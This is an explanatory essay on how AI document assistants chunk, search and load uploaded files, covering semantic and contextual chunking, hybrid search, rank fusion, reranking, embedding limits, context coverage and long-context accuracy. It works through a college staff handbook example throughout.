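Qu, Bao and Tu (2024), in *Is Semantic Chunking Worth the Computational Cost?*, compared semantic chunking with chunks of a fixed number of sentences. On each of four collections of ordinary documents, fixed-size chunks did better at finding the right document, by 1.4 to 3.7 points out of 100. At finding the exact evidence sentences, the two methods were within 2 points of each other on all five collections tested. Semantic chunking did clearly better only on some artificial documents made by joining short, unrelated texts. On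 one such collection it scored 81.9 against 69.5. A PDF that combines a dozen separate policies is rather like those documents, so a college with such a file might see some benefit.

A low score for fixed-size chunks in a much larger comparison is good evidence against tiny chunks, but little evidence about fixed-size chunks of a normal length. Shaukat, Adnan and Kuhn (2026), in *A Systematic Investigation of Document Chunking Strategies and Embedding Sensitivity*, tested 36 methods in six subject areas with five embedding models. They used nDCG, a score from 0 to 1 that is higher when the most useful passages come nearer the top of the results. Chunks of two paragraphs, with one paragraph overlapping, came first with 0.459, while a fixed-size method scored 0.244. Its chunks were 100 characters long, which is about one sentence, and the other plain fixed-size versions used 50 tokens, one-sixteenth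 of OpenAI's default.

*QESChunker* (2026) gives a better reason to think that careful cutting can help. Its method chooses where to cut each document using sample questions, written by people or by a model, whose supporting text is known. In nearly all tests on five collections, it retrieved the complete evidence for a question more often than existing methods, which don't use information about what people are likely to ask. A builder can get some of the same benefit by writing one short passage for each common question.

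### Giving a chunk its context back

Other methods let cuts separate related text and try to compensate afterwards. One searches small chunks but gives the model larger ones. The software divides each section into small chunks and records which section each came from. When a small chunk matches the question, the model receives the whole section or a large part of it. Shaukat and colleagues call this parent-child chunking, and their version used parents of 500 tokens and children of 100. In the college's case, a match on the leave row could also give the model the footnote. This doesn't help with the pension sentence, because a small chunk that mentions only "this period" may never match the question.

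Anthropic's *Introducing Contextual Retrieval* proposed a solution to that problem in 2024. For each chunk, a language model is given the whole document and the chunk, and writes a note of 50 to 100 tokens explaining where the chunk fits in the document. The software adds the note to the start of the chunk and indexes the two together. The note on the pension sentence might read, "From the staff handbook's section on paid family leave, also called parental leave." The chunk would then match the employee's question, and if the software also passes the note to the model that answers, the model can identify which period the sentence refers to.

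Anthropic measured how often relevant material was missing from the first 20 results, across computer code, fiction and scientific papers. The notes alone reduced this from 5.7 to 3.7 per cent. Adding a keyword index that also included the notes reduced it to 2.9 per cent, and then adding reranking reduced it to 1.9 per cent. Anthropic put the one-off cost of generating the notes at $1.02 per million tokens for documents of 8,000 tokens. A long handbook would cost more per token, since the model has to process the whole document again, or reuse a stored copy, for each chunk. Anthropic's article is written for developers and does not mention Claude Projects.

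Late chunking, also from 2024, adds context to the embeddings without writing any notes. Normally the software divides the document into chunks first and then computes each chunk's embedding separately. In late chunking, the embedding model first processes the whole document and produces a list of numbers for every token, reflecting both the token and the surrounding text. The software then marks off the chunks and averages the lists within each one. The embedding of a chunk containing "this period" can therefore partly reflect "family leave" from an earlier page.

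Late chunking has two drawbacks for the college. Many of the embedding models researchers use for it take in about 8,000 tokens at once, so the software would have to process the handbook in about 15 sections, with no context passing between them. Late chunking also changes only the index, so the model that writes the answer still receives the phrase "this period" without its context.

*Context is Gold to find the Gold Passage* (2025) compared the methods on eight collections chosen or rewritten so that a passage often depends on the rest of its document. One has 120 questions about a single insurance document, worded to be ambiguous to anyone who doesn't know how the document is organised. Another, Covid-QA, has questions about medical papers. The scores are nDCG over the first ten results, out of 100.

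| Method | Average of eight collections | Insurance document | Covid-QA | Indexing time per document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain chunks | 52.0 | 12.4 | 61.7 | 18 ms |
| Late chunking | 61.0 | 41.0 | 40.0 | 16 ms |
| Notes written by a model | 72.4 | 100.0 | 60.7 | 1,891 ms |

On the insurance document, plain chunks nearly always failed, and adding the notes solved the problem completely. Late chunking made results noticeably worse on Covid-QA, where questions and passages tend to share technical terms and the extra context mostly added noise. The notes took over 100 times as long to prepare, but this was still under two seconds per document, so the extra time matters only for very large collections.

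Jalocha and Michelsen tested the notes on a harder set of questions, keeping only those for which neither embedding search nor keyword search had put the right passage among the first ten results. Chunks without notes would therefore score zero by design. With notes added, embedding search found the passage for 55 per cent of the 158 Danish questions and 59 per cent of the 300 Polish ones. In a sample of the failures they examined, the notes were usually the cause. Some merely paraphrased the chunk, and others described the wrong topic or repeated a reference such as "paragraph 1" without explaining it.

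Late chunking also depends heavily on the embedding model. Merola and Singh (2025), in *Reconstructing Context*, found that it cut the nDCG score on medical documents from 0.246 to 0.070 with one model, BGE-M3, but made almost no difference with another. In a direct comparison, late chunking scored 0.309 and Anthropic's method scored 0.317. That gap is too small to mean much with only 50 questions, and the Anthropic-style version also used keyword search and reranking.

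On more ordinary material, these methods may not be worth the trouble. *When Is Complex Chunking Worth It?* (Caspari, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) compared eight methods on collections of up to 6 million documents. With one embedding model, all eight found 98.5 to 98.9 per cent of the relevant documents in the first 100 results on a collection of 10,000 Wikipedia articles. With the same model on a million web documents, the share was 57.1 per cent for plain 512-token chunks, 50.5 per cent for late chunking and 48.0 per cent for semantic chunking. Adding the document's title to each chunk, which takes almost no extra work, gave 57.3 per cent.

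Caspari and colleagues counted a search as successful if it found any part of the right document, so their results can't show whether a method keeps an exception with its rule. Their questions also weren't designed to depend on context, unlike those about the insurance document. A staff handbook, with its footnotes, cross-references and phrases like "this period", seems closer to the insurance document than to a Wikipedia article. For a library of such documents, adding context to the chunks will probably help more than finding better places to split the text.

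### Small chunks and large chunks

An embedding has to represent everything in its chunk. If a chunk contains only the table row about leave, its embedding will be close to that of a question about leave. In a 4,000-token chunk that also covers pensions, sick pay and parking, the row has little effect on the embedding, so the search may miss the chunk. But the large chunk is far more likely to include the footnote, the column headings and the sentence that explains "this period".

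The best chunk size also varies with the kind of question. *Rethinking Chunk Size For Long-Document Retrieval* (2025) tested sizes from 64 to 1,024 tokens. On technical support documents, where answers tend to be long explanations, the first result contained the answer for 4.8 per cent of questions with the smallest chunks and 71.5 per cent with the largest. Size mattered less for simple factual questions about Wikipedia articles. The comparison favours large chunks because a single 1,024-token result contains 16 times as much text as a 64-token one. A fairer test would give the model the same total amount of text at every size.

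Bennani and Moslonka tested different chunk sizes and recommend 150 to 300 tokens for factual questions. With larger chunks, fewer separate passages fitted within the limit on retrieved text, and the model more often responded that the text didn't contain an answer. They used a small model and Wikipedia questions that a sentence or two could usually answer, so chunks of this size may be too short for policies with conditions and exceptions. They advise checking the findings on legal and technical documents.

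People who build a custom GPT can't count on a particular chunk size, but they can write text that works with most sizes. If a rule, its conditions and its exceptions fit within 300 words, at least one chunk will contain them all under OpenAI's developer defaults. If they fit within 100 words, they have a good chance of staying together even in chunks of 256 tokens. The college could also replace "this period" with "the period of family leave" and split a long salary table into several short ones that each repeat the column headings.

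## Searching for the relevant passages

After the software cuts the library into chunks, it has to pick a few for each question. A chunk is relevant if it helps answer the question. Software can't measure relevance directly, so it starts with similarity, or how closely a chunk resembles the question.

Similarity and relevance often differ. Suppose the handbook says, "If you are unsure how much parental leave you get, contact Human Resources." This sentence is very similar to the employee's question but doesn't help answer it. The table row with the 12 weeks is relevant but looks much less like the question. If an amendment reads only "In section 14.2, replace 12 with 16", the most important text for answering the question hardly resembles it.

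In June 2026, OpenAI's developer guide *Retrieval* gave an example using the question "When did we go to the moon?" A sentence dating the first lunar landing to July 1969 scored 65 per cent for similarity of meaning and 0 for shared words. A sentence about eating a moon cake scored 28 per cent for meaning and 40 for shared words. Ranking by meaning works better here, but the second-ranked sentence, at 43 per cent, names Neil Armstrong as the first man on the moon without giving a date.

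### Whether a search happens at all

An assistant doesn't necessarily search its attached files for every question. In November 2026, OpenAI described its file search for developers as a tool that runs when the model decides to use it. The German company Aleph Alpha similarly describes its *File Search*, in which a single turn of the conversation may involve one search, several or none. Developers can force a search through a setting in their code, but the builder of a custom GPT has to rely on written instructions.

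Some users report that such instructions don't always work. In *Custom GPT Knowledge Versus External Actions*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a user described a GPT that gave accurate answers only when the label "Searching Knowledge" appeared. Telling it to use its files every time didn't work consistently, although replying "Please try harder" sometimes did. Another user suspected that the larger of the GPT's two files was too long. This is one person's account of an older version of the product, so it doesn't show how often GPTs skip the search today.

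The college's leave question is risky in this respect because a model can answer it fluently from general knowledge. A question about a numbered form at the college is safer, since the model has little to fall back on. OpenAI's tool returns a list of the queries it ran, so developers can check whether it searched. Other people can look for a citation. Aleph Alpha's assistant adds citations only when the model bases its answer on retrieved passages, so an answer without one is suspect.

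### From question to query

According to OpenAI's guide *Assistants File Search*, as it read in August 2026, the software rewrites the question, splits a complex one into several searches, runs both a keyword search and a semantic search (one based on embeddings), and reranks the results. OpenAI was then about to shut down the interface the guide describes, but its newer tool also combines the two kinds of search. A forum user states in *Understanding the Algorithm Behind ChatGPT's Custom GPTs and Improving RAG Accuracy* that custom GPTs work similarly. The claim is plausible, but it doesn't come from OpenAI.

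Rewriting removes conversational padding. One of OpenAI's examples turns "I'd like to know the height of the main office building" into "primary office building height". This also replaces "main" with "primary", which would hurt a keyword search if the document says "main". Another example turns a question about safety regulations for transporting hazardous materials into "safety regulations for hazardous materials", which drops "transporting". If a rewrite dropped "fixed-term" from a question about leave, the search could easily return the rule for permanent staff.

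Splitting helps with questions that have two parts. "How much parental leave do I get, and does the college keep paying into my pension?" needs two passages that may have little in common, and a separate search for each is more likely to find both. (Some assistants also search again after reading the first results.)

### Scoring by meaning and by keyword

Semantic search usually compares two embeddings by their cosine similarity, which depends on the angle between them when each list of numbers is treated as an arrow in space. To calculate it, the software multiplies the two lists number by number, adds up the products, and divides the sum by the lengths of both arrows.

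Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the calculation. If a question has the embedding (3, 4) and a chunk has (4, 3), multiplying the matching numbers gives 12 and 12, which add up to 24. Both embeddings have length 5, so the similarity is 24 ÷ (5 × 5) = 0.96. A chunk with the embedding (5, 0) scores 15 ÷ 25 = 0.60. Scores range from −1 for embeddings that point in opposite directions to 1 for those that point in the same direction.

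Keyword search usually uses a formula called BM25. It adds up a score for each query word that appears in a chunk, with three adjustments that InfoQ summarises. Rare words count for more, so in a staff handbook "sabbatical" outweighs "leave". Each repetition of a word adds less to the score, so twenty mentions of "leave" don't score twenty times as much as one. The formula also corrects for length, because a long chunk is more likely to contain any given word by chance.

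### Merging the two rankings

Cosine similarities and BM25 scores are on different scales, so adding them makes little sense. Reciprocal rank fusion avoids the problem by using only each passage's position in the two rankings. In its common form, a passage gets 1/(60 + rank) from each ranking, and the software adds the two values.

Suppose the leave table ranks 1st by meaning but only 30th by keyword, because it contains the word "family" and not "parental". The sentence about contacting Human Resources ranks 4th by meaning and 2nd by keyword.

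| Passage | Rank by meaning | Rank by keyword | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave table | 1 | 30 | 1/61 + 1/90 = 0.0275 |
| "Contact Human Resources" | 4 | 2 | 1/64 + 1/62 = 0.0318 |

The useless sentence ranks first because it did fairly well in both rankings. The method is designed to favor such passages, which usually helps because a passage that matches in both meaning and wording is more often relevant than one that matches in only one. But the preference is so strong that a passage that comes first in one ranking and is missing from the other scores 0.0164, less than a passage that comes 60th in both (0.0167).

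OpenAI lets developers give one ranking more weight than the other. To put the leave table ahead in this example, the ranking by meaning would need about six and a half times the weight of the keyword ranking. Changing the weights that much to fix one question would probably worsen the results for others.

### Reranking

The order matters less if a reranker then rescores the top passages. An embedding model processes each chunk before anyone has asked anything, so the embedding can't take the question into account. A reranker processes the question and a passage together, and can therefore detect that the passage mentions parental leave without giving an amount, or that it applies to a different group of staff. Reranking every chunk in a large library would be slow, so the software reranks only the best results from the first search.

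Microsoft tested its own search service and found that hybrid search followed by reranking worked best. Microsoft sells that service, but reranking also helped in Anthropic's tests. However, a reranker can't recover a passage that the first search missed, and that search could well miss the college's terse amendment.

### Why one embedding can't return every combination

Most semantic search uses one embedding per chunk, which limits the groups of chunks it can return together. If embeddings had only two numbers, each chunk would be a point on a circle, because cosine similarity uses only an embedding's direction. A question would also be a point on the circle, so with four chunks at north, east, south and west, the two closest to it would always be neighbours. The search could return four of the six possible pairs, but never north with south or east with west, however the question was worded.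 With a third number per embedding, the four points could be spread over a sphere so that all six pairs were possible.

Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, turned this into a general rule. They required a clear gap in score, written 2γ, between the lowest-scoring right document and the highest-scoring wrong one. Two questions that call for different groups of documents must then have embeddings at least 2γ apart. One can draw a ball of radius γ around each question's embedding, and none of these balls will overlap. They all have to fit inside a larger ball of radius 1 + γ, which has room for only so many. If an embedding has d numbers, and the search must be able to return every possible group of k documents out of n, then

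d ≥ log(number of possible groups) ÷ log(1 + 1/γ).

With γ = 0.1, a library of 10,000 documents needs at least 233 numbers per embedding to cover every possible group of 100 documents, and at least 1,354 to cover every group of 1,000. A college needs far fewer. For the handbook's 299 chunks, the formula gives 30 numbers to cover every group of 20. The default in OpenAI's August guide was 256 numbers per embedding.

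The formula gives only a minimum. When Weller and colleagues let a computer adjust the embeddings freely to return every pair among 100 documents, each embedding needed more than 18 numbers, rather than the formula's 4. Extrapolating from such trials, they estimated that 512 numbers would be enough for every pair among about 500,000 documents. A typical staff library holds far fewer documents, so embedding length alone is unlikely to explain why the college's assistant misses an amendment.

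### The LIMIT test

Weller and colleagues also built a test called LIMIT to measure how well real embedding models handle many overlapping combinations. It has 50,000 short profiles of invented people, each listing just under 50 things the person likes. Each of the 1,000 questions takes the form "Who likes X?" and has exactly two right answers. These answers all come from the same 46 profiles, paired in nearly every possible way.

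Recall at k is the share of the needed documents that appear among the first k results. Single-embedding models reached at most about 20 per cent recall at 100 results, while BM25 was close to perfect. Even when the library contained only the 46 profiles, the best embedding model found less than 60 per cent of the right answers in its first two results. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a language model, answered all 1,000 questions correctly when given them at once with all 46 profiles. The task is easy for a model that can read the text, which is a good argument for reranking.

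Later work has mostly rejected embedding length as the reason for these failures. *On Strengths and Limitations of Single-Vector Embeddings* (Archish S, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) points out that five numbers per embedding are enough in principle to represent LIMIT's right answers. *R²ᵏ is Theoretically Large Enough for Embedding-based Top-k Retrieval* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2026) proves that the length needed depends on how many documents a question calls for, not on the size of the library.

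Neither result requires a clear gap in score, and Weller and colleagues accept that short embeddings are enough without one, given unlimited numerical precision. But the gap matters in practice. In *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?*, Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues (2026) analysed one of the short constructions. For a library the size of LIMIT, it guarantees a gap of only around 10⁻²⁰, so a tiny rounding error could reverse the order. They also proved that embeddings can have nearly the largest possible gap at a length that grows only with the logarithm of the library's size, so doubling the library adds only a little to the length needed.

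So models can fail to produce the right embeddings even when those embeddings exist. Wikum, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard*, measured this on 20 collections. They kept the document embeddings fixed and used the known right answers to search for the best possible embedding of each question. On nearly all the collections, such an embedding could find at least 95 per cent of the right documents. The embeddings that models computed from the questions rarely found more than 50 per cent, and often less than 25. Twelve of the collections are deliberately difficult, with questions that need reasoning and share few words with the right documents, so models should do better on questions about a staff handbook.

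Extra training helps, but the reported gains differ. Weller and colleagues trained a model on examples similar to those in LIMIT and raised its recall at 10 only to 2.8 per cent, while S and colleagues raised it from about 1 to about 40 per cent. The two studies used different models and training data. In the second, the extra training also cut recall at 100 on ordinary web questions by more than 40 per cent.

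### Using several embeddings per passage

Multi-vector search keeps an embedding for every token instead of one for the whole passage, and scores passages token by token. The query "Who likes quokkas?" can then match the one word "quokkas" in a long list, whereas a single embedding would average that word with dozens of other items. ColPali applies this method to page images.

Wikum and colleagues trained a multi-vector model and a single-embedding model on 700 of LIMIT's questions and tested them on the other 300. Both learned the training questions perfectly, but on the test questions the multi-vector model found 99.8 per cent of the right answers and the single-embedding model found 6.8 per cent.

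LIMIT might simply suit multi-vector search, so a second test is useful. *Retrieval Needs Multivectors* (Agarwal, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) proves that for some tasks the length of a single embedding must grow exponentially with the number of conditions in a question, while a set of embeddings grows much more slowly. The paper also introduces ANDOR, a test with 50,000 invented products and questions that combine several requirements, each of which allows alternatives, such as a jacket that is red or blue and also cotton or linen. Multi-vector models did 2 to 10 times as well as single-embedding models before extra training, and about twice as well after it. The gap remained even when one model produced both kinds of embedding and learned them together, so differences in training are an unlikely explanation.

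The drawback is a much larger index, and the user of a ready-made assistant normally can't choose this method. Hybrid search is more widely available. According to VentureBeat, the LIMIT researchers recommend it to developers. They also suggest that a system which keeps finding only one of several needed documents is hitting the limits they identified. That diagnosis seems too quick for a small library. The college's search could find the handbook but miss the amendment because the amendment never mentions leave.

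Irrelevant files also make the search worse. When S and colleagues added about a million web passages to a small collection of scientific abstracts, recall at 10 fell by roughly 20 per cent for single embeddings. A college that uploads old newsletters and meeting minutes "just in case" gives the search more chances to return the wrong passage.

### Five hard cases for the college

The employee who asks about "parental" leave when the table says "family" needs a search by meaning. Weller and colleagues tested such cases by replacing the items in the small version of LIMIT with synonyms, such as "spectacles" for "glasses". BM25's score fell by more than 89 per cent. Qwen3, an embedding model, did better, but its score still fell by 38.9 per cent. Hybrid search can also favour the wrong document. If the college runs OCR on its 2019 memo and the memo says "parental leave", the memo may rank above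 the newer table because it matches the question in both meaning and keywords. Using both names in the current policy reduces that risk.

An exact form number is the reverse case. Someone who asks where to send form HR-27 doesn't need a passage about HR-72, but the two passages may have very similar embeddings. *Taxonomy of the Retrieval System Framework* (2026) uses the term "lexical collapse" for what happens when a model compresses a text of any length into one embedding of fixed size. Embedding models can also have trouble with particular names. *With Argus Eyes* (2026) found blind spots for individual entities in ready-made models and showed that they are partly predictable. Databricks' *AI Search retrieval quality guide* recommends hybrid search for product codes and error codes, and the same reasoning applies to form numbers. Keyword search gives a rare code a lot of weight, but it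 may miss "HR 27" if the question says "HR-27", so the college should write its form numbers the same way in every document.

Negation is difficult for both methods. "Which staff can't take family leave?" has nearly the same words as "Which staff can take family leave?", so passages about who qualifies may well rank first. This is inferred from how the methods work, not measured, because LIMIT and ANDOR don't include negated questions. A reranker or the answering model can still catch the negation if the search retrieves the right passage. But the college's table has only a blank cell for staff with under a year's service, so the search has no text to match. Adding a sentence saying that these staff get no paid family leave would solve that.

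A near-duplicate policy may be the most dangerous case, because the wrong passage looks convincing. Suppose the college has a second handbook for its research staff, copied from the first, but with 10 weeks of leave instead of 12. The two leave sections will have almost the same embedding and the same keywords. ANDOR is the closest measured comparison, because its wrong products fail only a few of the conditions in the question. Single-embedding models did badly on it.

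Labelling files is more practical than changing the type of embedding. In June, OpenAI's developer tools allowed up to 16 labels on each file, such as a staff group or a date, and could exclude files by label before the search began. Databricks calls such filtering the "biggest lever for retrieval quality". Filtering by staff group works only if the assistant has the employee's group, so it may have to ask. Someone building a GPT without these filters can name the staff group in every passage about leave, or make a separate assistant for each group.

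Keyword search mostly fails when the question is in a different language from the document. A German-speaking employee might ask, "Wie viel Elternzeit bekomme ich nach 18 Monaten?" This question shares only the number 18 with the English handbook, so keyword search might return a rule about parking zone 18. An embedding model trained on several languages can place "Elternzeit" near "parental leave", but rank fusion would still count the irrelevant keyword results. The builder can instruct the assistant to search in English and answer in the language of the question, then test this by asking the same question in both languages and comparing the passages it cites.

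## How much of the library the model reads

The search compares an employee's question with all 299 chunks of the college's handbook, but the model that writes the answer receives only a few of them. Coverage is the share of the library's text that the model receives for one question, and it can be tiny even when every upload has succeeded. If a custom GPT holds 20 files of 2 million tokens each and the model receives 16,000 tokens, coverage is 0.04 per cent.

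Low coverage does no harm when one passage answers the question and the search finds it. An employee who asks where to send form HR-27 needs perhaps 50 tokens out of 120,000. Low coverage becomes a problem when a question depends on many passages, or on every document in the library.

### How much one search returns

OpenAI's guide to its older developer tools gives the clearest published figures. With GPT-4 and o-series models, a search gave the model up to 20 chunks by default, with a limit of 16,000 tokens in total. Twenty chunks of 800 tokens reach that limit exactly and make up 13 per cent of the handbook. Larger chunks wouldn't have raised the total, because only three chunks of the maximum size, 4,096 tokens, fit within the limit.

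Overlap can reduce coverage further. If the search returns 20 consecutive chunks from the handbook, each one after the first adds only 400 new tokens. The model then receives 800 + 19 × 400 = 8,400 tokens of unrepeated text, or 7 per cent of the handbook.

As of June, searches in OpenAI's newer tools returned 10 results by default and 50 at most. At 800 tokens each, 10 results cover 7 per cent of the handbook and 50 cover a third, before allowing for overlap. In November, OpenAI let developers change the number of results in its file search tool and warned that fewer results might make answers worse. Its guide doesn't include a token budget, so the old figure of 16,000 may no longer apply. Custom GPTs may use different settings.

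A developer using Google's File Search described a tighter limit in *Investigating undocumented File Search retrieval limits that cap grounding at ~5 chunks*, a post on Google's forum. Each question retrieved about five chunks from two or three documents. In a test involving four research papers, Gemini cited all four authors, but only two of the citations were supported by retrieved text. The developer attributed the other two to the model's training. This is one person's report, and Google may have changed the limit since.

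A Claude Project can hold up to about ten times what fits in the context window, so Claude can read at most about a tenth of a full project at once.

### The loading rule in ChatGPT Enterprise

In June 2026, OpenAI described how much uploaded text ChatGPT Enterprise loads directly, and noted that the rule could change. If the documents total less than 110,000 tokens, ChatGPT includes all of them. If the only document is longer than that, ChatGPT includes the first 110,000 tokens. It would leave out the last 10,000 tokens of the college's handbook, and many handbooks put their appendices at the end.

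If several documents together exceed the limit, ChatGPT splits 55,000 tokens evenly among them, then divides another 55,000 in proportion to the text each one has left. For files of 20,000, 60,000 and 150,000 tokens, the even split gives each file 18,333. That leaves 1,667, 41,667 and 131,667 tokens, or 175,000 in all, and the other 55,000 covers 31.4 per cent of each remainder.

| File length | From the even split | From the proportional split | Total loaded (rounded) | Share of the file |
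|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 18,333 | 524 | 18,900 | 94% |
| 60,000 | 18,333 | 13,095 | 31,400 | 52% |
| 150,000 | 18,333 | 41,381 | 59,700 | 40% |

Short files do best under this rule, but even the shortest one here is missing about 1,100 tokens, or nearly two pages.

Adding a file can also push out text that the model used to receive. Say the library holds the handbook and a 600-token amendment. ChatGPT loads the whole amendment and at least 82,500 tokens of the handbook, including the leave table at token 60,350. Then someone uploads 150,000 tokens of committee minutes. The handbook now gets about 42,000 tokens, or 51,000 if ChatGPT gives the amendment's unused share to the other files. Either way, the model no longer receives the leave table unless a search finds it. (This assumes that ChatGPT loads each file from the beginning, which OpenAI states only for single documents.)

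According to OpenAI's page, GPT-series models ran one search per prompt, while o-series models typically ran two or three. The o-series was therefore better suited to a question covering several topics, such as early retirement, parental leave and overseas transfers. These numbers are probably out of date, since OpenAI removed GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini from ChatGPT in February 2026.

The window's size may also have changed. AI Toolbox's *ChatGPT Character and Word Limits*, a third-party guide, lists 27,000 to 128,000 tokens for ChatGPT's Instant mode and 256,000 to 400,000 for reasoning, depending on the plan. OpenAI says the amount of text loaded varies with how people use the files, so a GPT's knowledge files may not get the full 110,000 tokens. Builders can allow for this by putting the rules people ask about most near the start of a file.

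### Questions that need every document

Suppose the college has 60 policies, and a manager asks how many of them mention contractors. A search that returns 20 chunks can show the model at most 20 policies. If 35 of them mention contractors, the model can give the right number only by luck.

*Structured RAG for Answering Aggregative Questions* (2025) gives a similar example from recruitment. To answer "Who is the youngest candidate?", a system has to retrieve every CV, because any CV it leaves out might belong to the youngest person. Comparing parental leave across 60 policies likewise requires a passage from each one.

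A model that has received only 13 per cent of the handbook can still write a fluent summary of that part, and someone who hasn't read the handbook won't notice what is missing. The assistant can easily answer "Does any document mention sabbaticals?" if its search finds a mention, but a "no" is reliable only if it has checked all the text.

A single search can miss some of the passages a question needs, even when it needs only two or three. Banerjee, Aijaz and colleagues (2026), in *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading*, tested this on 609 news articles, using questions that each needed two to four facts from different articles. The first ten chunks contained at least one of the facts needed for 82 per cent of the questions, but all the facts needed for only 19 per cent. The college's leave question also needs two passages, the table row and the amendment. The test used only embedding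 search, and hybrid search or several rewritten queries might have found more.

### Loading everything instead

The simplest way to have the model read more of the library is to put all of it into the context window. The argument that large windows make retrieval unnecessary has three premises: the library fits, the model uses all of it equally well, and the cost is acceptable.

Whether the library fits depends on the product as much as the model. According to AI Toolbox, the GPT-6 models have a window of 1,050,000 tokens when developers use them directly. That window would hold the handbook eight times over, but not a GPT's 20 files at their maximum size. ChatGPT's smallest window, 27,000 tokens, would hold less than a quarter of the handbook.

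In early tests, models did not use every part of a long text equally well. In "Lost in the Middle" (2023), Nelson Liu and colleagues asked models questions about a set of documents and varied where the relevant information appeared. Accuracy was highest when that information came at the start or the end and lower when it came in the middle, as *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026) recounts.

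Some newer models are much less sensitive to position, but this depends heavily on the surrounding text. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs*, placed a school maths problem either in the middle or at the end of a long text. When the rest of the text was 64,000 tokens of solved problems, MiMo-v2-Flash correctly answered 96 per cent of the problems placed at the end and 8 per cent of those placed in the middle. Three of the four newer models tested scored within 6 points of their end score when the problem was in the middle. But when the surrounding problems were given without solutions, all four did worse in the middle, by 16 to 56 points across the lengths tested.

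When a problem was in the middle of the text, 76 per cent of the five older models' wrong answers matched the answer to one of the surrounding problems. A staff handbook might cause the same kind of mix-up because it has many similar rules for different groups. The comparison isn't exact, though, because Zhang and colleagues put the question itself in the middle, while an assistant can put the user's question after the documents. When the researchers added a second copy of the problem at the end of an 8,000-token text, every model scored within 4 points of its normal accuracy.

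Accuracy also falls when the evidence, rather than the question, is buried in the text. In *General Decision Models* (2026), DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.3 did worst when the supporting sentence was near the middle of the text, even though the texts were only 4,000 to 16,000 tokens long. Adding irrelevant text can also lower accuracy. *Context-Length Robustness in Question Answering Models* (2026) kept the difficulty and the evidence constant, and accuracy fell as irrelevant text was added.

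Models have quickly improved at finding one particular item. In a common test, a model must find one of eight similar items hidden in a long text, such as the second poem about a certain topic. In *Long Context Benchmarks* (March 2026), Claude Opus 4.6 scored 76 per cent at a million tokens and Gemini 3 Pro scored 24.5 per cent. GPT-5.4 scored 36.6 per cent at 512,000 to a million tokens. In the same range, GPT-6 Astra scored 96.3 per cent, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026). The software developer Simon Willison wrote that OpenAI "may have vanquished" one of the continuing problems with long texts.

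Questions that depend on the whole text are harder. *Oolong* (Bertsch, Pratapa and colleagues, 2025) gave models long lists of short texts and asked, for example, how many belonged to a given category. Each text was easy to classify on its own, and a count that was off by one still earned 0.75 of a point. At 128,000 tokens, a little longer than the college's handbook, most models scored below 50 per cent. The researchers found that the models struggled mainly to pick out the relevant items and combine them. A higher reasoning setting made little difference beyond 64,000 tokens for one small model, GPT-5-nano.

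Those were models from 2025, and the strongest models of late 2026 may do better. *GraphNIAH* (October 2026) tested two smaller models on reasoning about networks of linked items placed among unrelated text. Gemini 3.8 Flash got 71 per cent right at 200,000 tokens and 60 per cent at 922,000, while GPT-5.6 Luna stayed between 38 and 44 per cent. Gemini's drop was small enough to be chance, and both models made many errors even on the shortest texts, so length may not have been the main problem.

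OpenAI charged developers $10 per million input tokens for GPT-6 Astra in September. At that price, sending the whole handbook costs $1.20 per question, or $1,200 a month for 1,000 questions, while sending ten 800-token chunks costs 8 cents per question, or $80 a month. OpenAI has separate rates for text cached from earlier requests, so sending the same handbook repeatedly may cost less. The computing work rises faster than the price. In the standard design, it grows with the square of the text's length, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains, so 15 times as much text takes about 225 times as much work.

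For a library as small as the college's, loading everything is still a good choice for ordinary questions, because it removes the risk that the search misses the amendment. Banerjee and colleagues found that GPT-5 answered 86 per cent of 50 questions correctly when it received the full text of all the needed articles along with 20 others, and 60 per cent when it received ten retrieved chunks. The test conditions favoured full text, since the search had to cover all 609 articles.

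In a fairer test, both methods worked from the same 11 research papers. Full text still beat the best version of search for all five models, by 0.05 to 0.13 on a scale from 0 to 1, though the test had only 38 questions. The questions identified a paper by an author's name or a few words of its title, and a chunk from the middle of a paper often contains neither. Each method fails in its own way, so Banerjee and colleagues don't conclude that full text replaces search.

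In the same study, asking the Claude Sonnet and Gemini models for the line numbers that supported their answers raised their accuracy by 9 to 19 points on texts of 300,000 to 900,000 characters. It made no difference on an easier test where the models were already close to perfect.

### Reading one piece at a time

For questions about a whole library, OpenAI advises asking about one document at a time. The manager could ask about each policy, "Does this mention contractors? Quote the sentence." This takes 60 questions, but the model can read each policy in full, and the manager can check the quotations and add up the results in a spreadsheet.

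To summarise many documents, OpenAI suggests summarising each one and then asking for a "summary of summaries". The process can have more levels. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes software that splits a text until each piece is short enough for the model, has the model process the pieces separately, and combines the results. Details can be lost in the early summaries. If the summary of the leave section keeps "12 weeks" but drops the exception for fixed-term staff, the final summary will lack that exception too. Asking for every exception and date in the first round makes such omissions less likely.

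Another method is to stop reading early. In *Retrieval Augmented Question Answering* (2025), the model reads the best-matching part of a long text first and moves on only if it can't yet answer. On average, this used less than half as many tokens as reading everything at once. But it could easily fail on the college's leave question, because the handbook's table seems to answer it, so the model might stop before reaching the amendment.

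Counting is more reliable when the information is already in a spreadsheet. In June, OpenAI said ChatGPT Enterprise uses Python code to process spreadsheets, and in November OpenAI listed counting rows with a particular attribute as something ChatGPT can do. If the college keeps a register of its policies with a column for contractors, attaching that register is a better way to get the count than searching the policies.

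### Indexes built from connections

A graph-based index helps a model answer broad questions by summarising the library in advance. In GraphRAG, the best-known version, a model reads every chunk and extracts the people, departments, policies and other things mentioned, and the relationships between them. As *Review of Inference-Time Scaling Strategies* (2025) describes, the software joins these into a network, divides the network into closely connected groups, and has a model summarise each group. When someone asks a question, a model judges which summaries are helpful and writes an answer from them. Because the summaries draw on the whole library, the answer can reflect documents that the model doesn't read when answering.

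Graph methods work best for questions that combine several facts. In *WildGraphBench* (2026), Microsoft's GraphRAG was the most accurate method on such questions, at 47.6 per cent, but graph methods showed no clear advantage on questions about a single fact. All the methods did poorly at writing summaries.

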